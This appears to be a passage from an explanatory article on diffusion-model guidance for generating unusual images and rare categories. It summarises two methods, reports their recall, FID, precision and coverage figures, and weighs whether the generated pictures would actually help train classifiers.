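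Ordinary guidance makes pictures more typical of their category. Singh, Verma and Ojha (2026), in *Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models*, reverse it. At each denoising step, their method does the following:

1. A classifier examines the noisy picture, and the sampler moves the picture in the direction that makes the requested category less certain.
2. The diffusion model predicts what the finished picture will look like.
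3. The classifier examines this prediction, and the sampler moves the picture back towards the category.

In idealised form, the sampler draws from a distribution proportional to

p(x_t | y) · p(y | x_t)^(−a) · p(y | x̂₀)^b,

where y is the category, x_t the noisy picture and x̂₀ the predicted finished one. A larger a gives more unusual pictures and a larger b gives more recognisable ones. In the earlier deer example, where night shots were harder to recognise, setting a to 0.5 and ignoring the last factor would raise them from 20% of the output to about 30%.

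A malformed deer is also hard to recognise, so the method needs the third step. On small ImageNet pictures, the unmodified model had a recall of 0.629 and an FID of 2.08. Two settings of the new method raised recall to 0.652 and 0.670, but worsened FID to 3.04 and 4.23. An earlier method, which trains extra networks to keep unusual pictures realistic, reached a recall of 0.681 with an FID of 5.70.

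The new pictures may still be invalid despite these gains, because outliers can inflate recall and this sampler is designed to produce them. Singh and colleagues show only a few higher-resolution examples, from three categories.

### Rare categories and real exemplars

Generating images of a rare category is a different task from generating unusual members of a common one. Ramachandran, Lal and Sra (2025), in *Cross-fluctuation phase transitions reveal sampling dynamics in diffusion models*, studied bird species and a wider set of plants and animals that Stable Diffusion generates poorly. They add noise to real pictures and record when one species becomes statistically indistinguishable from another. During generation, they apply guidance only while the noisy pictures carry information about the species. A second version also blends in one real picture of the species, with matching noise.

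| Method | Birds: precision | Birds: recall | Birds: coverage | Plants and animals: precision | Plants and animals: recall | Plants and animals: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard guidance | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Timed guidance | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Timed guidance and a real picture | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.31 |

Both versions improved every score over standard guidance, so the extra variety did not reduce measured realism. But the gains are small, and at least two thirds of the real pictures remained uncovered. For birds, adding the real picture raised precision but slightly lowered coverage, though the drop was within the margin of error. That might happen if the generated birds stay close to the one in the picture. The scores also don't measure whether a bird has the markings of the right species, which a classifier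 would need to learn.

Neither set of results includes a model trained on the generated pictures, so they don't show that the unusual examples are useful. *UtilGen* (2025) comes closer by generating and weighting images according to their usefulness to a classifier. Its learned weights made training faster and raised training accuracy early on, but that doesn't show that the classifier makes fewer mistakes on rare real images. To test this, a developer could have experts identify the generated species without seeing the prompts, train one classifier with the pictures they accept and one without, and compare the two on real photographs of each species.
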